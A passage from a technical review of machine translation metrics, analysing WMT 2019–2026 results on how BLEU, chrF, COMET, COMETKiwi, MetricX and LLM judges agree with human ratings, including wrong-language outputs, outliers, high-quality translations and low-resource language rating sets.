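| Sentinel | the source alone | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The source-only sentinel gives every system the same average because all systems translate the same texts. Its SPA of 0.509 is therefore the baseline for a metric that ignores the translations. COMETKiwi-22, one of the best reference-free metrics of 2022, scored barely higher. Only metrics that used large language models clearly beat chrF at the system level, including some of the twelve LLM judges that the organisers ran.

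Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the string-based metrics surprising and say it needs further analysis. They suggest that the difficult texts, the longer and therefore fewer segments, and the wider range of languages and translation quality may have contributed. They ruled out the choice of SPA as a cause because ordinary pairwise accuracy gave almost the same results, with 0.783 for chrF and 0.701 for COMET-22. Leaving out translation systems that developers may have tuned to a metric raised COMET-22 to 0.770, level with BLEU, but raised COMETKiwi-22 only to 0.551.

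### A reversed ranking in Egyptian Arabic

Results for individual languages vary far more than the averages. Against the second set of human ratings, Lavie and colleagues report an SPA of 0.878 for MetricX-25 in Icelandic but 0.330 in Egyptian Arabic. COMETKiwi-22 falls from 0.741 to 0.102 between the same two languages. BLEU's SPA is 0.913 in Bhojpuri but 0.566 in Russian, although Russian has much more text and a long history at WMT.

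COMETKiwi-22's SPA of 0.102 means that it ranked the Egyptian Arabic systems almost exactly backwards. The human and metric p-values differed by about 0.9 on average. When raters cannot tell two systems apart, the p-values can differ by only about 0.5. A difference of 0.9 requires both the human ratings and the metric scores to clearly separate the two systems, but in opposite directions, and this must have happened on nearly every pair. Neither noise nor a narrow range of quality can produce so low a score.

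A likely cause is that some systems wrote in the wrong variety of the language. Lavie and colleagues found that systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for Egyptian Arabic. Some wrote a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, and some wrote Serbian in Latin script instead of Cyrillic. The automatic scores the organisers used to choose systems for human rating showed no major problem with these systems.

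COMETKiwi-22 receives an English source and an Arabic translation, with no indication of which kind of Arabic the reader wants. Fluent standard Arabic is probably closer than Egyptian Arabic to the text its underlying model was trained on, so the metric may score a standard Arabic translation too high when the reader wants Egyptian. BLEU and chrF partly avoid this mistake if the reference is in Egyptian Arabic, because a translation into standard Arabic will match fewer of its words.

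### Detecting unusable translations

Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics can identify individual failures. They called a translation catastrophic if its human score was below 10 out of 100, and for each metric they chose the threshold that best identified these translations. They measured success with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic) and recall (the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged). They also treated the second annotator as a metric.

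| F1 in % | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 24 | 13 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 | 14 | 13 |
| BERTScore | 84 | 51 | 50 | 36 | 16 | 10 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 | 42 | 15 | 13 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 | 44 | 18 | 12 |
| BLEU | 80 | 39 | 18 | 35 | 14 | 9 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 41 | 17 | 9 |
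| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 13 |

The high F1 scores for Egyptian Arabic are little evidence that the metrics can detect catastrophic translations. A threshold that flags every translation has perfect recall, and its precision is p, the share of translations that are catastrophic, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Nineteen metrics, including the source-only sentinel, scored exactly 76% in Egyptian Arabic, and none scored less, so 76% is almost certainly the result of flagging everything. Solving for p gives 0.61, so about three in five of the rated translations into Egyptian Arabic were catastrophic. MetricX-25, at 77%, barely distinguished them from the rest.

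By the same calculation, the catastrophic share in Bhojpuri is at most about 10%. chrF scores 36% here, twice the sentinel's score but less than half the second annotator's. COMETKiwi-22 was one of the best detectors in Bhojpuri even though it ranked systems poorly on average, so the two abilities do not necessarily go together.

The second annotator's scores help separate bad metrics from unreliable ratings. In Russian, the second annotator reached only 13%, no better than COMETKiwi-22 or the source-only sentinel. If two people can't agree on which translations are catastrophic, a metric's low score isn't evidence that the metric is bad. In Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, the annotators agreed well and the metrics scored far lower, so the low scores in those languages are due to the metrics.

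Two of these results do not fully fit the wrong-variety explanation. chrF scored only 17% in Serbian, although it should easily isolate Latin-script translations, which share almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. Either most catastrophic Serbian translations had some other fault, or raters gave many Latin-script translations more than 10 points. COMETKiwi-22's 84% in Egyptian Arabic is also odd, because low scores from a metric that ranks systems backwards should not identify the failures. The metric may have detected problems other than dialect, or the threshold search may have allowed high scores to indicate failure.

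A rough calculation tests whether a preference for standard Arabic could explain the size of the drop in Egyptian Arabic. Suppose that twelve of twenty systems wrote standard Arabic and received very low human scores, which would roughly match the 61% of catastrophic translations. Of the 190 pairs of systems, 96 would then contain one system from each group. A metric that confidently preferred standard Arabic in all 96 would score zero on those pairs. If it averaged 0.67 on the other 94, its SPA would be 0.33, which is MetricX-25's actual result. COMETKiwi-22's 0.102 is too low to explain this way, because it would require an average of only 0.21 on the remaining pairs. Perhaps the systems mixed the two varieties to different degrees, and COMETKiwi-22 gave lower scores to systems whose output was more Egyptian.

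### Russian instead of Kazakh

Stronger evidence that metrics overlook the output language comes from the preparations for WMT 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how references were built for language pairs that had none. Seven language models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document. A program ranked the candidates by MetricX-24 and by CometKiwi-XL, and kept the one with the best average rank. These two metrics are an earlier MetricX and a larger COMETKiwi than those in the WMT25 results.

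When the researchers ran a language identifier on the winners, it labelled 154 of them as the wrong language. Nine of these were Indonesian texts that the identifier had mistaken for Malay, which leaves 145. Almost all the rest were in three languages:

| Intended language | Wrong-language winners, of 198 | What the candidates contained instead |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 63 | 50 Ukrainian, 13 Russian |
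| Kazakh | 54 | 51 Russian |
| Armenian | 14 | 13 Russian |

Kazakh is a Turkic language unrelated to Russian, and Armenian has its own alphabet, so similarity between the languages does not explain the metrics' errors. A reader of Kazakh would notice the wrong language from the first word. In each case, the substitute was a language from the same region or with the same script that had far more training data.

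Kanojia and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from any candidate that the identifier assigned to the wrong language. The penalty grew with the identifier's confidence. This eliminated all the wrong-language winners. The average MetricX score became only 0.05 points worse on a scale from 0 to 25, because a candidate in the right language had usually scored nearly as well. This suggests that the output language has almost no effect on the metrics' scores, which would be enough to reverse a ranking if the systems that use the wrong language write more fluently than those that use the right one.

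A second selector, which favoured the candidate most similar to the others, still left 87 documents in the wrong language by the language identifier's count, Indonesian included. Several models had made the same substitution, which made their outputs more similar to one another and so more likely to be selected.

Wrong-language output only partly explains why reference-free metrics did badly in 2025. Kanojia and colleagues rescored 25,824 translations from WMT25 in seven language pairs, none involving Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai or Serbian. Kendall's τ between metric and human system rankings averaged 0.29 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for CometKiwi-XL and 0.12 for xCOMET-XL, a related learned metric that also marks errors. If ties are ignored, the metrics ordered about 65%, 59% and 56% of system pairs as people did. The target languages include Chinese, Japanese, Russian and German, so a shortage of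 text can't be the general explanation.

The same data show that a given score can mean different things in different languages. Kanojia and colleagues took the translations that people had rated best and averaged their scores within each language pair:

| Language pair | Human score (ESA) | MetricX-24, lower is better | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 98.9 | 5.03 | 0.650 | 0.463 |
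| Czech–German | 98.7 | 3.98 | 0.550 | 0.446 |
| English–Estonian | 88.9 | 8.26 | 0.697 | 0.564 |
| English–Icelandic | 83.4 | 7.57 | 0.647 | 0.520 |

CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL both scored the Estonian translations above the German ones, although human raters scored the Estonian ten points lower. Different people rated each language and may have used the scale differently, so the true gap is uncertain. Still, a developer who accepted only translations with a CometKiwi-XL score above 0.6 would tend to reject excellent German and accept weaker Estonian. MetricX-24 ranked the four language pairs in an order closer to the human ranking.

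### Bhojpuri, Russian and the quality of the reference

BLEU probably agrees well with human raters in Bhojpuri largely because the systems varied widely in quality. Some produced a mixture of languages and others produced proper Bhojpuri, a difference that both raters and a word-matching metric can detect. In high-resource languages, many translations are nearly perfect, so systems are harder to rank. BLEU's higher agreement in Bhojpuri (0.913) than in Russian (0.566) therefore does not show that it measures the quality of a single Bhojpuri sentence better than that of a single Russian one.

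A wide range of quality among systems raises a metric's agreement with human judgment only if the main difference between the systems moves the metric's score in the right direction. Egyptian Arabic had an extremely wide range, but COMETKiwi-22 agreed less with human judgment there than in Icelandic.

The English–Russian reference was also weak. The WMT raters scored the human references along with the machine translations. The reference ranked somewhere between ninth and eleventh of 19 in English–Russian, between eleventh and thirteenth of 19 in English–Chinese, and between ninth and twelfth of 21 in Czech–German. In five other pairs, including those into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, it ranked first without a tie.

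Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's average system-level agreement in these two groups. With the weaker references, agreement fell by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF, 0.151 for BLEU and 0.148 for BERTScore. It fell by only 0.043 for COMET-22, which uses the source as well as the reference. Agreement rose by between 0.1 and 0.2 for several reference-free metrics.

Poor references are a plausible cause of the string-based metrics' losses. If half the systems translate better than the reference, a metric that rewards similarity to it will penalise some of their improvements. But the pairs with weak references also all have well-resourced target languages, where the systems are good and probably close in quality. That narrower range would lower agreement even with excellent references. The gains of the reference-free metrics may partly reflect Egyptian Arabic, which is in the strong-reference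 group. If such a metric scored 0.1 there and 0.7 in the other four pairs, its average for that group would be 0.58. An average of 0.7 in the weak-reference group would then look like an improvement of 0.12.

When string-based metrics rank systems, their agreement with human judgment is not always lower for low-resource languages. BLEU agreed with human judgment far better in Bhojpuri than in Russian, and the quality of the reference translation and the differences between systems seem to matter more than the amount of text in the language. For single translations, however, metrics correlated poorly with human judgment in low-resource languages on test sets designed to expose weaknesses, including one for African languages.

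Learned metrics follow the rule more closely, but Icelandic is an exception. It has only a few hundred thousand speakers, yet MetricX-25 reached 0.878. Icelandic has been part of WMT since 2021, so human ratings existed for training, and nobody reported systems that answered in the wrong language. The failures in Egyptian Arabic seem to come from the metric's inability to detect when a system writes in the wrong dialect, and the same metric might do well if every system used the right one.

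### Ties in Maasai and Egyptian Arabic

Segment-level results for these languages need even more care. Several metrics have identical segment-level scores for Maasai, and the same is true for Egyptian Arabic, probably because of tie calibration rather than because the metrics order translations equally well. If a metric's order is no better than calling everything a tie, calibration ties every pair, and all such metrics receive the same minimum score.

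The source-only sentinel can be used to check this. It gives all translations of a segment the same score, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs that human raters tied. That share averaged 19% across the fourteen language pairs with references and was 33% for Italian and Maasai together. If a metric's accuracy in one language exactly matches the sentinel's, that result reflects only the human ratings.

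A high share of ties would not be surprising in either Maasai or Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues note that Maasai raters often marked the whole segment as an error, usually because the system had invented the text. In Egyptian Arabic, if 61% of translations were catastrophic and all of those scored exactly zero, more than a third of all pairs would be ties. If only four in five of those scored zero, about a quarter would be. Italian raters mostly marked short, isolated errors, so the combined average for Italian and Maasai describes neither language well. At the system level, that average was 0.583 for MetricX-25 and 0.593 for the sentinel that uses only the translation as input.

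### The 2026 results

The next edition took place in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. Its evaluation task covered 21 language pairs, and participants who could not process them all were to prioritise eight. According to WMT's (2026) task description, each reference was a human translation, a corrected machine translation or a fully automatic one, depending on the language pair. Raters used a new version of ESA that shows three systems' translations at once, which should make scores more comparable between systems.

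The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organisers' findings paper under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan translation team, reproduces some of its system-level results, averaged over the eight priority pairs:

| Metric | SPA in 2025 | SPA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.890 |
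| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.885 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.862 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.724 |

Tencent published these figures to promote its own metric, which it added to the table, but it had little reason to bias the rows for older metrics. The metrics have not changed since 2025, so the higher values must come from the new languages, systems, references or rating method. chrF still scored higher than COMET-22, though the gap shrank from 0.080 to 0.028, so its strong result in 2025 was not peculiar to one test set. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 0.924 without a reference.

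At the segment level, WMT replaced calibrated accuracy with a correlation. It measures how closely the difference between a metric's scores for two translations tracks the difference between their human scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736, COMET-22 0.610, chrF 0.601 and COMETKiwi-22 0.426. These scores cannot be compared with the segment-level results of 2025.

Automatic references could create new differences between languages. Ten of the sixteen pairs for which Kanojia and colleagues built references had no human reference. In the human evaluation, the automatic references were as good as the strongest systems where the selection program had kept a translation from a leading commercial model, but scored up to 17 ESA points lower elsewhere. Weak references hurt string-based metrics most in 2025, so the agreement of these metrics with human judgment may now depend on which model supplied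 the reference for a language.

The 2026 averages could also hide another failure like the one in Egyptian Arabic. COMETKiwi-22's average of 0.724 over eight language pairs could come from 0.1 in one pair and 0.81 in each of the other seven.

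## Re-analysed translation data: agreement among strong systems

A metric's correlation with human ratings can be high for one language pair even if it ranks the best systems poorly, just as a high average over many languages can hide a failure in one of them. In 2019, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings of 22 English–German systems was 0.969 (an older program for computing BLEU gave 0.921). In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) recalculated the correlation while progressively removing the weakest systems. It was below 0.5 for the ten best systems and negative for the best six and the best four.

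The first correlation was so high because of one outlier in their scatterplot, a system far worse than the rest that both BLEU and the raters scored very low. Most of the other systems cluster together, and the correlation among them is about 0.5.

The narrower range could account for much of the fall. By the range restriction formula, 0.969 drops to 0.5 if the standard deviation of the human scores for the ten best systems is about 0.15 times that for all 22, which is possible when one outlier stretches the full range. But range restriction can't make a positive correlation negative, because the correlation only approaches zero as the range shrinks. Either BLEU tends to score the worse of the top systems higher, or the negative values are due to chance. Chance is quite likely, because if the true correlation were 0.2, six systems would show a negative value about 36% of the time and four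 systems about 42%. The two negative values aren't independent evidence, since the best four systems are also among the best six.

Ma and colleagues found that, as weaker systems dropped out, agreement with human judgment showed a clear downward trend for BLEU and similar metrics in seven of the eighteen language pairs: German–English, German–French, English–German, English–Kazakh, Lithuanian–English, Russian–English and Chinese–English. They name English–Czech, English–Gujarati, English–Russian and Kazakh–English among the pairs without a strong decline. In English–Chinese, agreement rose. In their conference slides, they described the decline as affecting most language pairs, which is more than the paper lists.

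Russian and Kazakh each appear on both lists, in opposite directions of translation, so language alone doesn't explain the decline. The raters may partly explain it. Crowd workers rated most of the output in English, while translation researchers did much of the rating in the other languages. Four of the seven declining pairs are into English, compared with one of the five exceptions. Noisier ratings from crowd workers would produce this pattern, but so would smaller differences in quality among the systems that translate into English.

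Of the metrics that declined, BERTr, which works like the recall half of BERTScore, fell the least and kept a positive correlation, though it was only tested on translations into English. Some reference-free metrics correlated better with human judgment as the weaker systems were removed, including UNI and UNI+ in German–English and Russian–English. They may be better at judging strong systems because they don't penalise a translation for differing from the reference. The slides list references that are "possibly worse than MT" among the remaining problems.

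The paper concludes that BLEU "is no longer a reliable metric for judging our best systems", provided that the human assessment is sound. But on English–German output from 2020, the metrics agreed far better with experts than with WMT's own raters, so poor ratings may explain some of the metrics' apparent failure on strong systems in 2019.

### Removing only the outliers

In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn objected to keeping only the top few systems. A correlation over four or five systems is unstable whatever their quality, so a fall in correlation as weaker systems are dropped is weak evidence that metrics fail on good systems in particular. The three researchers removed only systems whose human scores were far from all the others, which keeps more of the data.

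Its rule for finding outliers takes the median human score, measures how far each system's score is from it, and multiplies the median of these distances by 1.483 to make the result comparable to a standard deviation. A system is an outlier if its score is more than 2.5 times this result away from the median score.

In the earlier invented example, five systems had human scores from 80 to 84 and a sixth had 50. The median is 81.5 and the median distance from it is 1.5, so one unit is 2.2 points and the sixth system lies 14 units away. The ordinary standard deviation would not have identified it as an outlier, because the score of 50 raises the standard deviation so much that the system is only 2.03 standard deviations from the mean, and no value in a set of six can be more than 2.04 away.

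The rule detects isolated systems but not a second cluster. Ma and colleagues suspected that the 2019 German–Czech systems fell into two groups, because the research systems were trained with almost no parallel text and the online services were ordinary translation systems. Two such groups can inflate a correlation as much as one outlier can, but they would also make the median distance large, so the rule would probably keep every system.

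Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, reported correlations with and without outliers. Fourteen of their eighteen language pairs had some. Removing them lowered BLEU's correlation in twelve of the fourteen, and it lowered that of COMET, in its 2020 version, in all fourteen, though sometimes only slightly. The results for translation from English were:

| Target language | Systems, before and after | BLEU | COMET |
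|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 12, 10 | 0.825 → 0.390 | 0.978 → 0.926 |
| German | 14, 11 | 0.928 → 0.825 | 0.972 → 0.863 |
| Polish | 14, 11 | 0.943 → 0.743 | 0.981 → 0.800 |
| Tamil | 15, 12 | 0.880 → 0.829 | 0.944 → 0.798 |
| Japanese | 11, 9 | 0.945 → 0.980 | 0.974 → 0.969 |
| Inuktitut | 11, 8 | 0.163 → 0.131 | 0.860 → 0.028 |

COMET's advantage over BLEU on strong systems varies by language. In Czech, BLEU appears to fail where COMET does not. With outliers removed, COMET is only slightly ahead in German and Polish, and BLEU is slightly ahead in Tamil and Japanese. In German–English, the two metrics are almost level at 0.778 and 0.773, down from 0.985 and 0.998 with the outliers included.

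Comparing two metrics on the same systems helps to separate the effect of a narrower range from that of a worse metric, because removing the outliers narrows the human scores by the same factor for both. In Czech, the formula gives COMET's fall if the spread of human scores shrank to 0.52 of its former size. The same shrinkage would have lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.825 to 0.61, but it fell to 0.39. This suggests that BLEU's errors were larger among the better Czech systems, though with ten systems the 95% interval around 0.39 runs from –0.32 to 0.82, so the extra loss may be chance. In German and Polish, BLEU's correlations were 0.83 and 0.74, higher than the 0.72 and 0.60 predicted from COMET's fall. These figures don't show that moving to stronger systems generally lowers BLEU's correlation more than COMET's.

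Inuktitut is the only one of these target languages with very little text available. COMET's agreement of 0.860 came almost entirely from separating the three outliers from the other eight systems, among which its agreement was close to zero. The raters judged only news text, while the test set also contained parliamentary debates, but even when the metrics are restricted to news, COMET's agreement falls from 0.858 to 0.152 once the outliers are removed. Eight systems are too few to show that COMET was useless on them. BLEU agreed poorly with the raters even with the outliers included, perhaps because Inuktitut expresses whole phrases as long words that rarely match a reference exactly.

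An outlier can also lower a correlation. TER counts the word edits needed to turn the output into the reference. Its correlation in Japanese rose from 0.297 to 0.801 when two outlier systems were removed. Mathur and colleagues ran TER without its option for Asian scripts, so it may have treated long stretches of Japanese as single words. A metric can also fail without outliers, even in a language with plenty of text. In English–Chinese, where the rule found no outliers, COMET's correlation over twelve systems was 0.007 and BLEU's was 0.928.

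### Single sentences from strong systems

Segment-level results involve thousands of comparisons, so small samples can't explain a fall there. Mathur and colleagues compared translations of the same sentence whenever their human scores differed by at least 25 points out of 100, and counted how often each metric preferred the higher-rated one. Converted to percentages, the results with and without translations by outlier systems are:

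| Language pair | Comparisons | Sentence-level BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech, all systems | 21,121 | 72% | 83% |
| English–Czech, no outliers | 10,283 | 60% | 74% |
| German–English, all systems | 16,584 | 71% | 74% |
| German–English, no outliers | 6,185 | 49% | 55% |

Unreliable human ratings explain part of the drop in agreement among good systems, even though the 25-point minimum applies in every row. Most sentences had too few ratings to average out a rater's mistakes. A gap of 25 points is usually real when one translation comes from a terrible system, but when both come from good systems, it is more often the result of one strict and one lenient rater. Another rater might not reproduce the order that the metric failed to predict.

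COMET agrees with human judgment 55% of the time in German–English, barely better than chance, and 74% of the time in English–Czech. Crowd workers rated the German–English translations, while a mix of crowd workers and researchers rated the English–Czech ones. Poorer German–English ratings could therefore explain much of the difference, but estimating how much would require repeated ratings of the same sentences.

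### Human translations among the systems

Mathur and colleagues also ran a test in which range restriction can't explain a fall in agreement. They added a human translation to the machine translations and used the metrics to score it against a second human translation. In English–German, the raters scored these human translations highly. Adding a very good translation widens the range of quality, so a metric with errors of the same size should agree better with the raters.

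For English–German, after the removal of outliers, BLEU's correlation with human judgment fell from 0.825 for the eleven machine systems alone to 0.458 when one human translation was added. chrF fell from 0.862 to 0.599, while COMET hardly changed, from 0.863 to 0.854. For German–English, BLEU fell from 0.778 to 0.480 and COMET from 0.773 to 0.759. These results are better evidence that string-based metrics misjudge excellent translations than any of the results from dropping weak systems.

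The reference translation is part of the problem. Human translators and machine translation systems both often follow the structure of the source, so machine translations may match a conventional reference better than a freer human translation does. To test this, the organisers had linguists paraphrase the English–German reference as much as possible. With the paraphrase as the reference, adding the same human translation raised BLEU's correlation from 0.830 to 0.868 and chrF's from 0.883 to 0.919, as expected when the range of quality widens.

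The remedy worked less well when the added human translation was the one that the linguists had paraphrased. BLEU's correlation fell to 0.665, probably because the linguists had deliberately avoided that translation's wording. Supplying all the references at once didn't help BLEU with the machine systems either. Its correlation was 0.822, about the same as with one reference.

The Chinese–English results show why agreement with human raters shouldn't be taken as accuracy. BLEU's correlation barely changed when the human translation was added, falling from 0.957 to 0.938. But WMT's raters had undervalued a human translation in this language pair, so BLEU and the raters agreed at least partly because both scored it too low.

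### Good translations of the same source

In the 2022 expert ratings, 51.5% of English–German translations had no marked error, as did 42.7% of English–Russian and 46.4% of Chinese–English translations. Comparisons of whole systems average over these translations, but a program that picks the best of several candidates has to compare individual translations.

Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, tested this ability on the English–German paragraphs of WMT 2023. They called a translation high-quality if its penalty was less than 5 points, which rules out any major error. For each source paragraph, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each metric's scores and the experts' scores for its translations, then averaged the correlations across paragraphs. They then repeated this using only the paragraphs whose translations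 were all high-quality.

The last column of the table shows the spread of human scores, relative to the full set, that would be needed to explain the whole fall. These values come from applying the range restriction formula to their results.

| Metric | All translations | High-quality only | Spread that would explain the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.303 | 0.146 | 0.46 |
| chrF | 0.267 | 0.136 | 0.50 |
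| COMET | 0.461 | 0.202 | 0.40 |
| CometKiwi (no reference) | 0.411 | 0.182 | 0.41 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.63 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.450 | 0.301 | 0.63 |
| MaTESe | 0.341 | 0.254 | 0.72 |
| GEMBA-MQM (no reference) | 0.462 | 0.368 | 0.76 |

The high-quality set has fewer paragraphs than the full data, so its correlations are less precise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore drew ten random samples from the full data, each the size of the high-quality set, and the second column shows the average results. When all translations were pooled, COMET's correlation was 0.578 in the full data and 0.584 in the samples, so the size of the data set does not explain the fall.

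The random-sample control doesn't rule out range restriction, because a random sample has about the same spread of quality as the full data. The high-quality set contains only translations with penalties between 0 and 5, many of them tied. Agrawal and colleagues say the narrow range and the ties may explain the lower correlations. A better control would match pairs by their gap in penalty, for example 0 against 3 and 10 against 13, though readers may not find the two differences equally important.

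The differences between metrics are more informative. All of them scored the same translations, so the spread of human scores shrank by the same factor for every metric. If this shrinkage alone had lowered the correlations, the last column would be about the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.40 to 0.76. With the shrinkage implied by GEMBA-MQM's result, COMET's correlation would have fallen to about 0.37, not 0.20. The formula is only approximate for averages of rank correlations with many ties, but the gap is large.

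So either COMET's errors are larger among good translations or GEMBA-MQM's are smaller. Both explanations are plausible given how the metrics are designed. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to list errors and their severity, much as the human experts do, and MaTESe is trained to mark error spans. Both metrics can give two faultless translations the same score. COMET was trained on slider ratings instead of marked errors, and it almost never produces a tie.

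BLEU correlated better with human judgment among translations of the same paragraph (0.303) than when all paragraphs were pooled (0.190). Agrawal and colleagues relate this to BLEU's original purpose of comparing several translations of one source. A BLEU score depends heavily on how many ways there are to phrase a text, so scores for different paragraphs are hardly comparable. For COMET, pooling raised the correlation from 0.461 to 0.584, because its scores also reflected which paragraphs were difficult.

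Agrawal and colleagues then tested whether metrics can identify an error-free translation without comparing it with another. They rescaled each metric's scores to a maximum of 1 and counted 0.99 or more as a prediction of "no errors". Nine of the fifteen metrics, including BLEU, chrF and the versions of COMET trained on slider ratings, never or hardly ever gave error-free translations such a score. xCOMET-XL and MetricX missed many error-free translations but were more often right when they predicted no errors. MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM found more of the error-free translations but also gave high scores to more translations with errors. GEMBA-MQM had the best balance in every language pair.

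The 0.99 threshold is strict for metrics that weren't designed to reach 1. A metric that gave every perfect translation 0.85 and every faulty one less than 0.80 would fail this test, although a threshold of 0.80 would separate the two perfectly. The result therefore shows that many raw scores can't be used directly to judge whether a translation is correct, but it leaves open whether these metrics can distinguish correct translations from faulty ones.

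The metrics in this study are now three years old. LLM judges reached much higher segment-level correlations at WMT 2026. But the averages Tencent's team reproduced cover translations of every quality, so they don't show whether agreement still falls as steeply among the good ones.

### Systems tuned to a metric

When a system keeps the candidate translation that COMET scores highest, or is trained on preferences generated by a metric, its metric scores rise partly because the translations improve and partly because both methods favour translations that the metric overrates.

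The size of the second effect depends on the correlation r between the metric's scores and true quality among the candidates. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, quality accounts for r² of the variance in the scores, and on average the same share of any gain from selection is real improvement. COMET's correlation is 0.461 for all translations of a paragraph and 0.202 for high-quality ones, so the real share of the gain would be 21% and 4%, respectively. These percentages are probably too low, because noise in the expert ratings also reduces the correlations. Still, a strong system that selects among good candidates can raise its COMET score a lot while improving its translations only a little.

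Tuning systems to a metric would make the metric worse at ranking them, even if the metric itself had not changed, because some systems would have been chosen for output that it wrongly scores highly. WMT25 offers a rough test. When the systems that developers may have tuned this way were left out, COMET-22 rose to match BLEU, whose score stayed at 0.770. If leaving out those systems had simply made the comparison easier, BLEU's score should have risen too.

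A few tuned systems can cause a loss of that size. If three of twenty systems were tuned, 54 of the 190 pairs would include at least one of them. To average 0.709 overall, COMET-22 would have to average about 0.56 on those 54 pairs and 0.77 on the rest. That 0.56 would be little better than the 0.51 of a metric that doesn't use the translations.

Tuning does not explain every metric failure in 2025, because COMETKiwi-22 stayed far below BLEU even without the suspect systems. Tuned systems may also be hard to identify, since developers don't always say how they selected their training data.

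### Human raters as the ceiling

The fairest standard for a metric scoring strong systems is how well another human rater would do. On the English–German TED talks of WMT21, the scores from two teams of expert annotators correlated at only 0.21 on single segments. Those segments covered all quality levels and came from many sources, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.20 to 0.37 that the better metrics reached on high-quality translations. But it suggests that some of the remaining disagreement between metrics and human ratings comes from disagreement among the raters.

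In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025), Proietti, Perrella and Navigli included human raters in their ranking of metrics. They found that the best metrics often ranked level with or above the human raters, but advise against concluding that metrics now judge translations as well as people do.

One reason for caution follows from the arithmetic of noisy ratings. Let R be the reliability of a single rating. Two equally good raters with independent errors then correlate at R with each other, and a metric that correlates at ρ with true quality correlates at ρ√R with either of them. The metric draws level with the second rater when

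ρ = √R

To match a single human rater, a metric needs a true correlation of 0.89 if the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, 0.71 if the reliability is 0.5, and only 0.46 if it is 0.21, as on the TED talks. The noisier the ratings, the easier it is for a mediocre metric to match a human rater. Averaged ratings are harder to match. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the mean of three has a reliability of 0.75, and a metric needs a true correlation of 0.87 to match it. A claim of parity therefore means little without the number of ratings per translation that the metric has matched.

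The calculation also assumes that raters make independent errors. A metric that has learned from earlier ratings by similar people may agree with the raters because it reproduces their preferences. In Chinese–English, for example, a metric that undervalued the human translation as the raters did could appear accurate.

Human raters agree much more about whole systems than about single segments, because system scores average over many segments. Two rounds of expert annotation disagreed on the order of only about four of 78 pairs of English–German systems. But experts are most likely to disagree about systems that are close in quality, and most pairs of strong systems are close. If experts re-rated the best five systems and reversed two of the ten pairs, a metric that ordered eight of the ten the same way as the first ratings would have done as well as the experts.

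## New human ratings in low-resource languages

For most low-resource languages, researchers had to collect human ratings before they could check a metric, because none existed. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (Wang, Adelani and colleagues, 2023) provided ratings for twelve language pairs that include an African language, with English–French as a control. *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added SSA-MTE, a much larger African set. For Indian languages, *IndicMT Eval* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) covered Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Tamil and Malayalam. *How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?* (Singh, Sai and colleagues, 2024) added Assamese, Kannada, Maithili and Punjabi.

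| Ratings | Language pairs | Systems per pair | Translations rated | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMTE | 13 | 1 | 6,682 | Pearson 0.80, after filtering |
| SSA-MTE | 13 | mostly 6 | 64,827 | Pearson 0.25 to 0.76 |
| IndicMT Eval | 5 | 7 | 7,000 | Kendall 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Four further Indian languages | 4 | 5 | 1,000 | Pearson 0.65 to 0.70 |

The SSA-MTE figure is the number left after filtering, but a later paper gives the set's size as over 73,000. Nearly all the correlations from these studies are for single translations, so they are lower than the system-level correlations from WMT.

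### Finding raters who agree

Full MQM proved too complex for raters without training in it, so Wang and colleagues simplified it. Native speakers marked additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated words, then scored from 0 to 100 how much of the meaning each translation kept. They rated fluency separately, and the researchers tested the metrics only against the meaning scores. At least two people rated each translation, and the researchers discarded translations whose scores differed by more than 34 points, which left 240 of the 520 in Igbo. The agreement of 0.80 therefore applies only to the translations they kept, and agreement was lower before they discarded the rest.

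SSA-MTE uses the same protocol, but only 300 translations per language pair have two ratings. Two native speakers split the rest, and 3,300 ratings cost about $590. The raters agreed too little in Igbo, Zulu and Lingala for Li and colleagues to test metrics on those languages.

For Igbo and Zulu, the researchers suspected that one of the two raters was better than the other. They trained a metric on eight other language pairs and kept the ratings from whichever rater agreed with it more. In Zulu, the two raters' rank correlations with the metric were 0.32 and 0.27, a weak basis for choosing between them. The researchers used these ratings only as training data, but this shows how hard it is to check a metric or a rater when the only two raters disagree.

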